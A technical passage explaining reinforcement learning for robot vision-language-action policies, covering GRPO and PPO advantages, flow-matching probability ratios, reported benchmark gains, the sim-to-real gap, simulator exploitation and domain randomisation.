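$R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $|\tau_i|$ is the number of actions in it, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the same probability ratio as in PPO. The outer average is over starting scenes. Li and colleagues set $G$ to 8, $\epsilon_L$ to 0.2 and $\epsilon_H$ to 0.28, which lets an action's probability rise from 10% to 12.8% in one round. Standard GRPO also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy. Li and colleagues left the penalty out, which cut training time by about 10% and slightly improved the results.

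Suppose two of the eight rollouts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success has an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure has an advantage of $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The two successes together have as much weight as the six failures. If seven of the eight succeed, each success gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. The less common outcome therefore has the larger effect per rollout.

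GRPO gives every action in a rollout the same advantage. If the robot grasps a bowl well and then drops it, GRPO makes both the grasp and the drop less probable. These errors average out over many rollouts, since good grasps are more common in successful rollouts, but they make learning noisier.

That may be why PPO has done better in direct comparisons. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA to pick up objects in simulation, and PPO beat every version of GRPO they tried. In *πRL*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained π0.5 on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, and PPO reached 97.9% while GRPO reached 91.5%. But Li and colleagues reached 96.9% on LIBERO with GRPO, from a weaker starting policy, so the difference may depend as much on tuning as on the algorithm. PPO remains a common choice. For example, *The Low-Rank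 Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) uses it as the base algorithm.

### Why the policy has to succeed sometimes

A group of eight failures gives only zero advantages, and so does a group of eight successes, so neither changes the policy. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

The chance that a group of eight rollouts includes both successes and failures is 99% for a policy that succeeds half the time, 34% for one that succeeds 5% of the time, and 8% for one that succeeds 1% of the time. Li and colleagues discard groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, and keep running rollouts until the batch contains only mixed groups. On LIBERO's longest tasks, this raised final success by about 15 percentage points. But at a success rate of 1%, about twelve groups in thirteen are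 discarded, and at zero, sampling could continue forever.

PPO has a similar problem. If the robot never earns a reward, the critic learns to predict zero everywhere, and no action looks better than another. Rewarding partial progress helps. Liu and colleagues gave a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it. With this reward, the original OpenVLA, which initially did poorly on their task, eventually performed about as well as a version that had first been trained to copy 140 demonstrations. The version trained on demonstrations needed half as much practice.

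Li and colleagues tested how a policy's initial success rate affects its gains from RL, using five simulated two-armed tasks and rewarding only success. Without any demonstrations of the tasks, the policy never succeeded, either before or after RL. With 100 demonstrations per task, RL raised average success from 7% to 25%, and with 1,000, from 28% to 50%. They conclude that RL helps little if the initial success rate is below about 5%. That threshold rests mainly on one task, picking up two bottles, where success rose from 1.2% to 4.3%. The initial success rate is only a rough guide to how much RL will help, since another task rose from 10% to just 19%, while moving a can next to a pot rose from 9% to 52%.

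### Flow-matching policies

PPO and GRPO both need the ratio $\rho$, and therefore the probability of the action the robot took. This is easy to compute for a token model, because the network outputs a probability for each possible token and the program multiplies the probabilities of the chosen tokens. A flow-matching policy such as π0 does not output such a probability.

In principle, the program could work it out afterwards. The starting noise follows a bell curve with a known density $p_0$, and the flow stretches this curve in some places and squeezes it in others. If the flow squeezes a range of starting values into half the width, the density there doubles. Over the whole path from noise $a^0$ to action $a^1$, this gives

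$$\ln p_1(a^1) = \ln p_0(a^0) - \int_0^1 \nabla \cdot v(a^\tau, \tau)\, d\tau$$

where $v$ is the direction that the network predicts and $\nabla \cdot v$, the divergence, measures how quickly neighbouring paths spread apart. For a chunk of 50 steps with seven numbers each, the divergence is a sum of 350 derivatives of a large network, at every point on the path. Programs usually estimate the sum from random samples, which adds error, and a policy that generates actions in four or five steps gives only a crude approximation of the integral.

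Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ReinFlow*, avoid the integral by adding a little fresh noise at every generation step. The next value no longer follows with certainty from the last one, and the program draws it from a bell curve instead:

$$a^{k+1} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(a^k + v_\theta(a^k, \tau_k, o)\,\Delta\tau,\; \sigma^2\right)$$

In the earlier example of flow matching, one number in the chunk started at −0.6, the predicted direction was 1.0, and a step of 0.2 took it to −0.4. ReinFlow makes −0.4 the centre of a bell curve with width $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, the program might draw −0.35. Suppose the robot succeeds and training changes the predicted direction to 1.1, which moves the centre to −0.38. The value it drew is now 0.03 from the centre instead of 0.05, so it has become more probable, and the ratio for this step is

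$$\rho = \exp\left(\frac{0.05^2 - 0.03^2}{2 \times 0.1^2}\right) \approx 1.08$$

Multiplying these ratios over every number and every generation step gives the ratio for the whole path from noise to action. This can differ from the ratio for the action itself, because different paths can end at the same action. Zhang and colleagues prove that the path's ratio still gives the correct gradient. RL treats each generation step as a small decision and makes the decisions that led to a good action more probable.

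A second, much smaller network learns how large $\sigma$ should be. Engineers remove this network after training, and the policy then generates actions without the added noise. During training, the noise also makes the robot explore. In a simulated walking task, a policy with $\sigma$ fixed at 0.01 hardly improved, while policies trained with more noise became about three times as good as the original. ReinFlow's own experiments used small policies in simulation, not VLAs.

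πRL applies the idea to π0 and π0.5. One of its two methods, Flow-Noise, closely follows ReinFlow. The other, Flow-SDE, uses a fixed noise schedule and adjusts the predicted direction to compensate, so that in theory the noise leaves the overall distribution of actions unchanged. Flow-SDE adds noise at just one randomly chosen generation step per chunk, which made training about twice as fast. The two methods gave similar results.

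The compensation is exact only for infinitely small steps, and π0 used four steps, so adding noise lowered its success rate. On one set of LIBERO tasks, π0 succeeded 65% of the time without noise, 56% at a noise level of 0.5, and 47% at 0.8. But the noise also made the policy explore, which more than made up for the lost performance. After 100 rounds of RL, Chen and colleagues tested the policies without noise, and the one trained at 0.8 succeeded 98% of the time, against 73% for the one trained at 0.2. The extra failures during training do little harm in a simulator, but on a real arm they mean more resets and more damage.

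Longer action chunks helped π0 before RL but not after it. Before RL, π0 succeeded 73% of the time when it carried out 20 actions at a time, compared with 65% for five at a time. After RL, the 20-action policy reached only 89%, while a ten-action policy reached 96%. With longer chunks, the policy makes fewer decisions per attempt, and each advantage estimate applies to more actions, both good and bad.

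SFT teaches a flow policy which direction to follow at every point between noise and action, but PPO adjusts those directions only at the few points that the rollouts visit, as *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* notes. The improvement from PPO may therefore not carry over if an engineer later changes the number of generation steps.

### What RL improved

The table gives success rates in simulation before and after RL. RoboTwin 2.0 is a set of tasks for two-armed robots, and Li and colleagues used twelve of them. The ManiSkill figures cover 4,352 combinations of objects, containers and tables. CALVIN requires the robot to complete five tasks in a row.

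| Study | Starting policy | Test | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | OpenVLA variant, 1 demonstration per task | LIBERO | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| Li and colleagues | OpenVLA variant, 50 per task | LIBERO | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| Li and colleagues | OpenVLA variant, 1,000 per task | RoboTwin 2.0 | 38.3% | 68.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | π0.5, 40 demonstrations in all | LIBERO | 77.1% | 98.3% |
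| Chen and colleagues | π0.5 | ManiSkill | 40.1% | 90.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | π0.5 | CALVIN | 61.3% | 87.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | π0 | CALVIN | 57.5% | 61.7% |

In the first two rows, one demonstration per task followed by RL gave a higher success rate (96.9%) than 50 demonstrations without it (91.0%). Somebody still has to build a simulated scene for each task and write a program that recognises success. Once those exist, extra practice requires only computing time.

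These scores date from 2025, and LIBERO is now a poor way to tell which policies are best. π0.5 reaches 96.9% through imitation alone when trained on all the demonstrations, yet it failed most of its trials on RoboDojo's real-robot tasks in 2026. The increases in the table are good evidence that RL works in a simulator, but a score of 98% on LIBERO does not mean that a robot is nearly ready for use.

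Liu and colleagues studied what kind of improvement RL brings by comparing two versions of OpenVLA on putting an object on a plate. One learned by imitating 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, a program that calculates efficient paths, and more demonstrations no longer helped it. The other imitated 140 demonstrations and then practised with PPO for about 42 hours on a single GPU. In familiar conditions, the imitation policy succeeded 78% of the time and the RL policy 94%.

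The gap was widest in tests that changed the movement required. When the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, the RL policy succeeded 80% of the time and the imitation policy 34%. When the simulator moved the object partway through the attempt, they succeeded 75% and 29% of the time. The RL policy had learned to try again after a missed grasp, while the imitation policy often continued as if it were holding the object. The gap was smaller with unfamiliar objects, where the RL policy succeeded 71% of the time and the imitation policy 45%.

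A motion planner rarely makes mistakes, so its demonstrations don't show how to recover from them. Human operators sometimes do make mistakes, so I expect RL to have a smaller advantage over a policy trained on human demonstrations. The experiment shows that practice teaches recovery, but it doesn't rule out that demonstrations could teach it too.

### What RL did not improve

RL did not make the policy much more robust to visual changes. With strong distracting textures over the objects and the arm, success fell by about a third for the RL policy (from 94% to 63%) and by slightly less for the imitation policy (from 78% to 56%). The RL policy still did better, but only because it started higher. Liu and colleagues suggest that neither kind of training makes a policy robust to more visual variety than the training scenes contain.

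Choosing between objects also remained difficult. In one of the πRL tests, the scene contained an extra plate or other container, and π0.5's success rose from 12% to only about 29%. Chen and colleagues froze the vision-language model during RL and trained only the action expert, which saves memory but prevents RL from changing how the model interprets the picture or the instruction.

The results on entirely new tasks conflict. Chen and colleagues trained policies on 45 tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark and tested them on five others. Success on the new tasks rose and fell during training without a clear gain. Li and colleagues held out nine LIBERO tasks, one at a time, and saw improvements of 5 to 37 percentage points on all of them. Further SFT on the other tasks often reduced success on the held-out task to zero.

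The difference probably comes from how new the tasks were. In one group of LIBERO tasks, the robot always picks up a black bowl, and only the bowl's position changes. Li and colleagues' starting policy had also apparently seen one demonstration of each held-out task, since OpenVLA scored zero on LIBERO without demonstrations. MetaWorld's held-out tasks require different movements. These results suggest that RL helps a policy perform movements it partly knows, including in new situations, and is less likely than SFT to erase other skills. There is little evidence that RL teaches a policy to do a new kind of task that it hasn't practised.

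### Behaviour that no demonstration contained

Within a task, though, RL can find a method that nobody demonstrated. In one of Li and colleagues' simulated tasks, the robot has to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, it grasped the can, carried it over and put it down. After RL, the policy pushed the can across the table instead. It also learned to push when the task was to place one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut", a shortcut by pushing. The policy could learn it because the reward is 1 whenever the can ends up in the right place, however it got there.

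Whether pushing is desirable on a real robot depends on the object and what is around it. Pushing a sealed can across an empty table is quick and avoids the risk of dropping it. But an open can might tip over, a heavy pan might scratch the table, and anything in the way would get pushed too. None of this affects a reward that depends only on the object's final position. The push completes the task as the engineers defined it, unlike the wrong-drawer failures in Luo and colleagues' experiment, so a higher success rate would give the engineers no reason to look for a problem.

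Pushing also relies more on the simulator's physics. A firmly gripped can moves with the gripper, but a pushed can's path depends on its friction with the table, which the simulator may get wrong. Li and colleagues ran simulation-trained policies on real arms, but on four other tasks, so they didn't find out whether the push would work on a real arm.

Engineers can discourage a shortcut if they think of it in advance. In the ManiSkill experiments, Chen and colleagues gave a reward of 0.1 for grasping the object, partly to prevent "impulsive throwing". Otherwise, an object thrown onto the plate would earn as much as one placed there gently. But a bonus like this deals with one shortcut at a time, and the pushing policy came from a reward that seemed to describe the task well.

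## Why behaviour learned in simulation fails on the real robot

The uncertainty about the pushed can is part of a general problem called the sim-to-real gap. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) defines the gap by comparing a policy's scores in simulation and in reality on the same measure. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a policy trained in simulation to hit a block with a hammer succeeded in 72% of simulated trials and 16% of real ones.

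To open a drawer, for example, a robot has to see the handle, reach it, grip it and pull. The simulation can differ from reality at every stage.

### What the camera sees

A simulated drawer may have the wrong wood grain, no reflections on its handle and no shadow under the gripper. A person would hardly notice these differences, but a network trained on the simulated drawer may not find the handle on the real one.

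Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, measured the effect of visual differences between simulation and reality using SIMPLER (also called SimplerEnv), a set of simulated copies of real test scenes. Their policies had learned from real data, so the simulated images were the unfamiliar ones. On opening and closing drawers, simulated and real success rates differed by 27 percentage points. Pasting a photograph of the real room behind the cabinet cut the difference to 20 points, and also matching the colours of the drawer and arm to the real ones cut it to 14. But with a realistic drawer and arm in front of the original simulated background, the difference rose to 33 points. Li, Hsu and colleagues suspect that inconsistency between parts of a scene is itself harmful.

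The appearance of the robot's own arm can also affect whether a policy succeeds. Octo-Base, an open-source policy, never succeeded when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded 29% of the time with one corrected version. To test whether this sensitivity also occurred outside the simulator, Li, Hsu and colleagues wrapped a real arm in gift paper. As in simulation, Octo-Base was more sensitive to the arm's appearance than RT-1-X, a policy trained on the same collection of robot data.

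A misaligned camera causes a different error, because the handle appears in the wrong part of the image even if the image looks realistic. If the real camera points two degrees further left than the simulated one, a handle one metre away appears about 3.5 centimetres from its true position, and the fingers can miss it. In both SIMPLER and real tests, moving the camera or changing the table's texture reduced success considerably, while different lighting and extra objects had little effect.

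The shapes of simulated objects also have to match the real ones. Simulators usually detect collisions using simplified shapes made of convex pieces, which have no hollows. If a crude simplification fills the space behind a drawer's bar handle, the simulated fingers can't hook behind it, and the policy has to learn another way to open the drawer.

### Friction, motors and starting positions

Once the gripper reaches the handle, friction matters. Suppose the drawer has a smooth knob, and two fingers each press on it with force $N$. The strongest pull before they slip is

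$$F_{\max} = 2\mu N$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. With $N = 20$ newtons and $\mu = 0.5$ in the simulator, the robot can pull with 20 newtons. If the real knob has $\mu = 0.3$, it can pull with only 12. A drawer that needs 15 newtons would open every time in simulation and never in reality. Engineers rarely measure these values. Li, Hsu and colleagues chose friction coefficients according to material, and found that varying the friction in the cabinet's joints, or the mass of a can and the grip on it, changed success rates by up to 15%.

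The motors may also respond differently. A common controller sets the torque $u$ at each joint by

$$u = k_p\,(q^* - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

where $q^*$ is the target angle, $q$ the actual angle and $\dot{q}$ its speed. The settings $k_p$ and $k_d$ are called stiffness and damping. When the arm is still, the first term has to hold up its weight, so the joint stops slightly short of the target. With a load of 5 newton-metres and a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian, the error is 0.05 radians, which puts the end of a 50-centimetre arm 2.5 centimetres too low. A simulator with a different stiffness would place the gripper at a different height.

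Copying the real robot's settings into the simulator is not always enough to make the simulated arm move like the real one. Li, Hsu and colleagues did this and replayed the commands from a recording of the real robot picking up a can, but the simulated gripper missed it. After they adjusted stiffness and damping until the simulated arm closely followed recorded paths, the gripper picked up the can with the same commands. Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, found this tuning largely unnecessary with a controller that compensates for gravity.

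Errors accumulate more if the policy commands speeds instead of positions. An arm that moves 2% too slowly ends a 40-centimetre reach 8 millimetres short, whereas a position controller keeps driving the arm towards the target. For this reason, *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested only policies that command positions.

Most simulators carry out commands instantly, while real motors take time to respond. If 100 milliseconds pass between the camera image and the resulting movement, a gripper travelling at 25 centimetres per second moves 2.5 centimetres in that time. A policy that learned in simulation to stop just before a drawer may therefore hit it on the real robot.

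Finally, the real task may start from a state the policy never practised from in simulation. Every simulated rollout might begin with the drawer shut and the cabinet in the same place, while a real drawer is slightly open or a real cabinet stands five centimetres further back. The policy can then fail even if the simulator is accurate at every step. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports how changes to nine tasks on a real arm affected five VLAs. Unfamiliar objects reduced success most, followed by new object positions. Rewording the instruction reduced it less, and changing the lighting or blurring the image reduced it least.

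### Errors of movement and errors of understanding

Jain and colleagues tried to separate the effect of images from that of motion by running a real arm and a simulated arm together. In one test, the policy saw real camera images, but its commands drove the simulated arm, and the real arm copied that arm's movements. Performance did not drop. In the other test, the policy saw simulated images while the simulated arm copied the real one, and performance fell by about 25% across three tasks.

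This suggests that the images were a bigger problem than the arm's motion, at least for a policy trained on real images. It is weaker evidence about friction, because the real gripper still touched real objects in the first test. The objects in the second test were simulated, so inaccurate contact may have caused part of the drop. The first test also made the arm finish each movement before starting the next, which hides most effects of delay. In later experiments, Jain and colleagues varied friction and mass by up to 20% and the motor settings by up to 10%, and every policy did worse.

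Failures can also be divided into errors of movement, such as closing the gripper beside a drawer handle, and errors of understanding, such as opening the wrong drawer. Errors of movement are more common in the best direct evidence, a study in which Choi and colleagues labelled 240 real trials of placing one object on another, half before RL in simulation and half after it. Errors of movement occurred in 67% of trials before RL and 18% after it, while errors of understanding occurred in 18% before and 7% after. Some trials had both.

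In some scenes with similar objects, errors of understanding were instead more common than errors of movement. When told to move a red knife with an ordinary knife nearby, the policy before RL made errors of understanding in six of ten trials and errors of movement in two. A flawed reward can also make errors of understanding common, as it did in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment.

Differences between simulated and real images can cause movement errors even when the simulated physics is accurate. If the real handle looks different from the simulated one and the policy misjudges its position by two centimetres, the fingers miss, and an observer records an error of movement. Images can therefore be the main source of the gap between simulation and reality even though most failures look like clumsiness.

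### How small differences add up

A policy may take hundreds of steps to open a drawer, so small differences between the simulator and reality at each step can add up to a large difference in success rate.

Let the state $s$ include everything relevant, including the camera image. After an action $a$, the simulator produces the next state with probabilities $P_{\text{sim}}$, and reality with probabilities $P_{\text{real}}$. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event $A$:

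$$d(s,a) = \max_A \left|P_{\text{sim}}(A \mid s,a) - P_{\text{real}}(A \mid s,a)\right|$$

For example, if the only possible outcomes are that the drawer moves or sticks, and it moves with probability 90% in the simulator and 88% in reality, the distance is 0.02. If the distance is never more than $\epsilon$, and both worlds start in the same state, then the success probabilities of a fixed policy over $T$ steps satisfy

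$$|p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}}| \;\le\; 1-(1-\epsilon)^T \;\le\; T\epsilon$$

We can compare a simulated attempt and a real attempt step by step. While their states match, the policy receives the same observation in both and can take the same action. The next-state probabilities in simulation and reality overlap by at least $1-\epsilon$, so we can pair the random outcomes to make the next states match with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The attempts therefore match for all $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^T$. Matching attempts either both succeed or both fail, so the success probabilities differ by at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^T$. Adding a chance of $\epsilon$ for each step gives the simpler bound $T\epsilon$.

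At 10 steps per second, a 20-second attempt at the drawer has $T = 200$. With $\epsilon = 0.002$, the simpler bound allows a difference of up to 40 percentage points, so a policy that succeeds 90% of the time in simulation might succeed only 50% of the time in reality. The tighter bound allows up to 33 points. If the starting states also differ by a distance of $\epsilon_0$, the difference can grow by at most $\epsilon_0$.

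The simpler bound is useless once $T\epsilon$ reaches 1, which happens at $\epsilon = 0.005$ for a 200-step task. Total variation distance also ignores the size of an error. If the simulated drawer always moves 10.0 millimetres and the real one always moves 10.1, the outcomes never match, so the distance is 1 even though the robot would open both drawers. Camera images have the same problem, since a rendered image almost never matches a real one pixel for pixel. The bound helps explain why long tasks are fragile, but engineers can't realistically use it to predict how often a VLA will open a drawer.

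Some tasks need more precision than the simulator has. For these tasks, *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) argues that transferring the best simulated policy to the real robot will probably fail, but that a simulation-trained policy may still help it explore.

### Why RL can widen the gap

Engineers usually check a simulator against recordings of an existing policy. RL then changes the policy, which may start to visit states where the simulator is much less accurate.

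Suppose a policy has two ways of opening the drawer. Pulling the handle works 70% of the time in simulation and 65% in reality. Wedging a fingertip into the crack above the drawer works 95% of the time in simulation, because of a flaw in the collision shapes, but only 5% in reality. If the policy initially uses the wedge in 2% of attempts, it succeeds about 70% of the time in simulation and 64% in reality, so the simulator looks accurate. RL then makes the policy use the wedge more often because it earns more reward in simulation, and once the policy always uses it, the success rate is 95% in simulation and 5% in reality.

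RL can learn behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong, which *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) calls simulator exploitation. The paper treats building a simulator as a game in which an opponent looks for the policy whose value differs most between the simulator and reality. A simulator's average accuracy on recorded data is a poor guide to this worst case, because RL searches for high scores even where the simulator is inaccurate. Abhishek Kadian and colleagues found an early example in navigation, where simulated robots learned to take shortcuts by sliding along walls.

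*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes an extreme case in which policies were trained in neural-network simulators learned from recordings of a four-legged robot walking. The policies fell in at most 0.2% of episodes in these simulators, but in all 80 episodes when tested in a conventional physics simulator. None of the 10,000 recorded rows was a fall, so the networks had no examples of falling to learn from. The failed policies' states and commands were also about seven times as far from the recorded data as those of a working policy. A simulator trained only on drawers that open smoothly might likewise never simulate a jam, so a policy could learn to yank the handle sideways.

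RL can improve a policy on the real robot even as the gap between its simulated and real success rates widens. Across five tasks, RL raised the average success of Jin and colleagues' policies from 18% to 53% in simulation and from 6% to 33% on the real arm. The real arm succeeded about six times as often, although the gap grew from 13 to 20 percentage points.

RL in simulation can also overwrite what a VLA learned from real images. The same weights process both real and simulated images, and each update adjusts them to earn more reward on the simulated ones. If every simulated handle is plain grey, the network may rely on that shade and lose features that helped it recognise scratched or shiny handles. This loss would not lower the reward, because the reward never depends on a real image. This is a form of catastrophic forgetting, and *Beyond Imitation* (2026) counters it by continuing to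 train on real demonstrations during RL. Freezing the vision-language model protects its weights, but the action expert can still learn to use the image features in ways that work only in simulation.

### How well simulated scores predict real ones

To test a simulator, researchers run several policies both in it and on real robots, and then calculate the Pearson correlation between the scores:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i - \bar{S})(R_i - \bar{R})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar{S})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}}$$

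Here $S_i$ and $R_i$ are policy $i$'s simulated and real scores, and $\bar{S}$ and $\bar{R}$ are the averages. A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. Three policies that score 60%, 70% and 80% in simulation and 10%, 20% and 30% in reality have a correlation of 1. A high correlation therefore helps engineers choose between policies, but they can't use it to predict how often the chosen one will open the drawer.

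In 2024, Li, Hsu and colleagues tested six policies in their simulator, SIMPLER, and found an average correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real performance. One of the six was a weak checkpoint from the very start of training, which makes a high correlation easier to get. On drawer tasks, the correlation was 0.94 when the simulated scene matched the real one, but 0.49 when they averaged over scenes with randomised appearance.

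SIMPLER has been less reliable for newer policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* reports a correlation of only 0.40 between SIMPLER and real-world results across five recent VLAs, compared with 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM, two newer simulators. Correlations varied widely around these averages. VLA-Arena's was 0.99 when instructions were reworded but 0.24 when the lighting was changed or the images were blurred. With only five policies, the estimates are also imprecise, since a single correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.99.

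Jain and colleagues got a correlation of 0.83 between simulated and real scores by building 3D copies of six real scenes from short videos. On LIBERO, nearly all of their policies scored between 90% and 95%, although their scores on the real robot ranged from low to high. *WorldComposer* (2026), which also models its simulated scenes on real ones, reports a correlation of 0.91 on three tasks. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked agreement on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate, where two policies succeeded both in simulation and on the real robot, and one failed in both.

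The highest correlations between simulated and real results come from learned simulators that generate video. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes one that closely reproduced the ranking of eight policies on RoboArena, a large set of real-robot tests. The simulator in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) did nearly as well with six policies, but its test was easier because it received each policy's action sequence in advance, so a mistake in the generated video could not affect the policy's next action. A simulator can also have a high correlation and still get the absolute scores wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites one based on Google's Veo video model that reached a correlation of 0.86 but underestimated how often the policies succeeded.

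| Source | Simulator | Policies | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Hsu and colleagues | SIMPLER | 6 | 0.92 |
| *A Practical Recipe* | SIMPLER | 5 | 0.40 |
| *A Practical Recipe* | VLA-Arena | 5 | 0.73 |
| *A Practical Recipe* | REALM | 5 | 0.79 |
| Jain and colleagues | PolaRiS | 5 | 0.83 |
| *WorldComposer* | WorldComposer | 4 | 0.91 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | HF-WM (learned) | 6 | 0.98 |
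| *When the World Is the Test Suite* | RoboWorld (learned) | 8 | 0.99 |

Brief training in the simulator can improve the agreement between simulated and real results by getting the policy used to simulated images. Fine-tuning on a few simulated demonstrations raised REALM's correlation from 0.79 to 0.88. But with 20 demonstrations per task, the policies' sensitivity to scene changes in simulation matched their sensitivity on the real robot less well than with no fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues also found that too much fine-tuning reduced the correlation. RL usually trains a policy in the simulator for much longer than this.

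These correlations may be too optimistic for RL because they come mostly from policies that learned by copying real demonstrations. Nothing in that training rewarded the policies for exploiting the simulator that later scored them. A policy trained with RL in the same simulator may score well partly because of the simulator's errors, and only real trials can show how much. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes SureSim, a method that combines many simulated rollouts with a few matched real ones to estimate real-world success. When the simulated results predicted the real ones poorly, adding more simulated rollouts made the estimate no more precise than one based on the real trials alone.

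## Varying, reconstructing and generating simulated scenes

No simulator matches a real robot exactly, but engineers can keep a policy from relying on any one set of simulator errors. In domain randomisation, they vary things like the table's height, the colour of the walls or the friction of a drawer knob from one simulated attempt to the next. A policy that works in all these versions is more likely to work in the real world. Engineers can also copy the real scene more closely, or use software to generate many different scenes.

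### Domain randomisation

Let $\xi$ stand for the simulator's settings, which the program draws at random from a distribution $p(\xi)$ chosen by the engineers. RL then looks for the policy with the best average return over all the settings:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta,\, \xi}\left[R(\tau)\right] \right]$$

The inner average is over rollouts $\tau$ in a simulator with settings $\xi$, and $R(\tau)$ is the return of a rollout. Imitation learning replaces the return with the error in copying the demonstrations and minimises that error.

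In the earlier drawer example, the drawer needed a pull of 15 newtons. A 20-newton grip was enough in the simulator, where the friction coefficient was 0.5, but not in reality, where it was 0.3. If the simulator instead draws the coefficient uniformly from between 0.2 and 0.8, the same grip opens the drawer only when the coefficient is at least 0.375, which happens in 71% of attempts. A 40-newton grip works at every value in the range, so RL shifts the policy toward it. On the real knob, this firmer grip can pull with 24 newtons, enough to open the drawer. This approach required guessing a range that included the real friction coefficient, but not measuring it.

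The policy has also become more forceful than most of the simulated knobs require, which could damage fragile objects such as eggs. Because training maximises average reward, a policy that fails at 5% of the settings loses only 5% of the reward, even if the real robot's settings are in that 5%. Randomisation also can't vary what the simulator leaves out. If the simulator treats a cable as a stiff rod, changing the friction won't make the cable sag.

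### Which variations help on a real robot

Jin and colleagues ran more than 10,000 trials on a real two-armed robot to learn which simulation settings are worth varying. The tasks were ringing a bell, placing an empty cup, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and handling two bottles. The policy was OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs a chunk of continuous actions at once. They trained it on 100 simulated demonstrations, and no real ones, for each task and each choice of settings to vary. The real trials included three table coverings, three lamp positions, up to eight irrelevant objects, and objects and positions new to the policy.

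These are the average success rates over the five tasks:

| Varied during training | Unfamiliar simulated scenes | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 7% |
| Irrelevant objects | 22% | 8% |
| Lighting | 26% | 13% |
| Wall and table textures | 27% | 15% |
| Camera position | 33% | 21% |
| Table height | 39% | 27% |
| Table height, camera position and textures | 46% | 34% |
| All five | 53% | 38% |

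Varying the table height and camera position helped more than any change to the scene's appearance alone. A policy can learn to lower the gripper by a fixed amount if the table height never changes. Varying the height forces it to estimate from the image how far down the cup is, which it also has to do when the real table is a centimetre higher than the simulated one.

The ranking may be different in another laboratory. This robot had a single forward-facing camera, and varying the camera's position probably helps less if engineers have measured that position precisely. None of the five settings affects contact. With all five varied, success on the hammer task reached 49% in unfamiliar simulated scenes but under 12% on the real robot.

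Changing the settings during an attempt also helped. Moving the simulated camera at every step instead of once per attempt raised real-world success by another six percentage points on average. Changing the textures at every step helped by about as much, and changing the lighting by less than one point. A wall that keeps changing colour is unrealistic, but the policy can't use it as a landmark, so it is more likely to rely on the cup. Jin and colleagues kept the table height fixed within each attempt so that the task remained possible.

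Jin and colleagues compared three levels of rendering and found that more realistic images improved real-world success. Turning on ray tracing, which calculates how light bounces around the scene, gave a clear improvement, but tracing more rays for a cleaner image added little. They also set gravity, friction and bounciness to extreme values, and found that realistic physics helped less than realistic images. However, they tested policies that imitate demonstrations. RL can discover and exploit errors in simulated physics, so accurate physics may matter more for RL than this test suggests.

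### How much RL adds to randomisation

Jin and colleagues used RL in an unvaried simulator to raise average real-world success from 5.6% to 33.4%. When they randomised the simulator during RL, the average reached 42.8%. Imitation without RL reached 38% with all five settings varied and only 100 simulated demonstrations per task, slightly better than RL without randomisation and about five points worse than RL with it.

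That comparison is confounded because the policies produced their actions differently. To use GRPO, Jin and colleagues replaced the continuous output with action tokens before RL. With unvaried demonstrations, the two versions scored about the same (7% and 6%), which suggests the change did little harm. But the researchers didn't train a token policy on varied demonstrations, so we can't tell from the experiment how much RL would improve one.

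Randomisation added 31 points to imitation and only 9 to RL, so RL and randomisation probably fix some of the same failures. Even in a simulator without randomisation, a policy that explores will often move its gripper to positions that no demonstration reached, and has to learn to succeed from there.

### Copying a real scene

Engineers can narrow the gap from the other side by building a digital twin, a simulated copy of the actual table, objects and robot. They usually start by walking around the scene with a phone camera. Software then turns the video into a 3D model, often by Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a very large number of soft, semi-transparent coloured blobs. To render a pixel, the program blends the blobs along the line of sight, from nearest to farthest:

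$$C = \sum_i c_i\, \alpha_i \prod_{j<i} (1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at that pixel. If a red blob with opacity 0.7 is in front of a fully opaque blue one, the pixel is 70% red and 30% blue. The software adjusts the position, shape, colour and opacity of every blob until the rendered views match the video frames. The results can look almost like photographs, and can reproduce reflections and worn surfaces that are tedious to model by hand.

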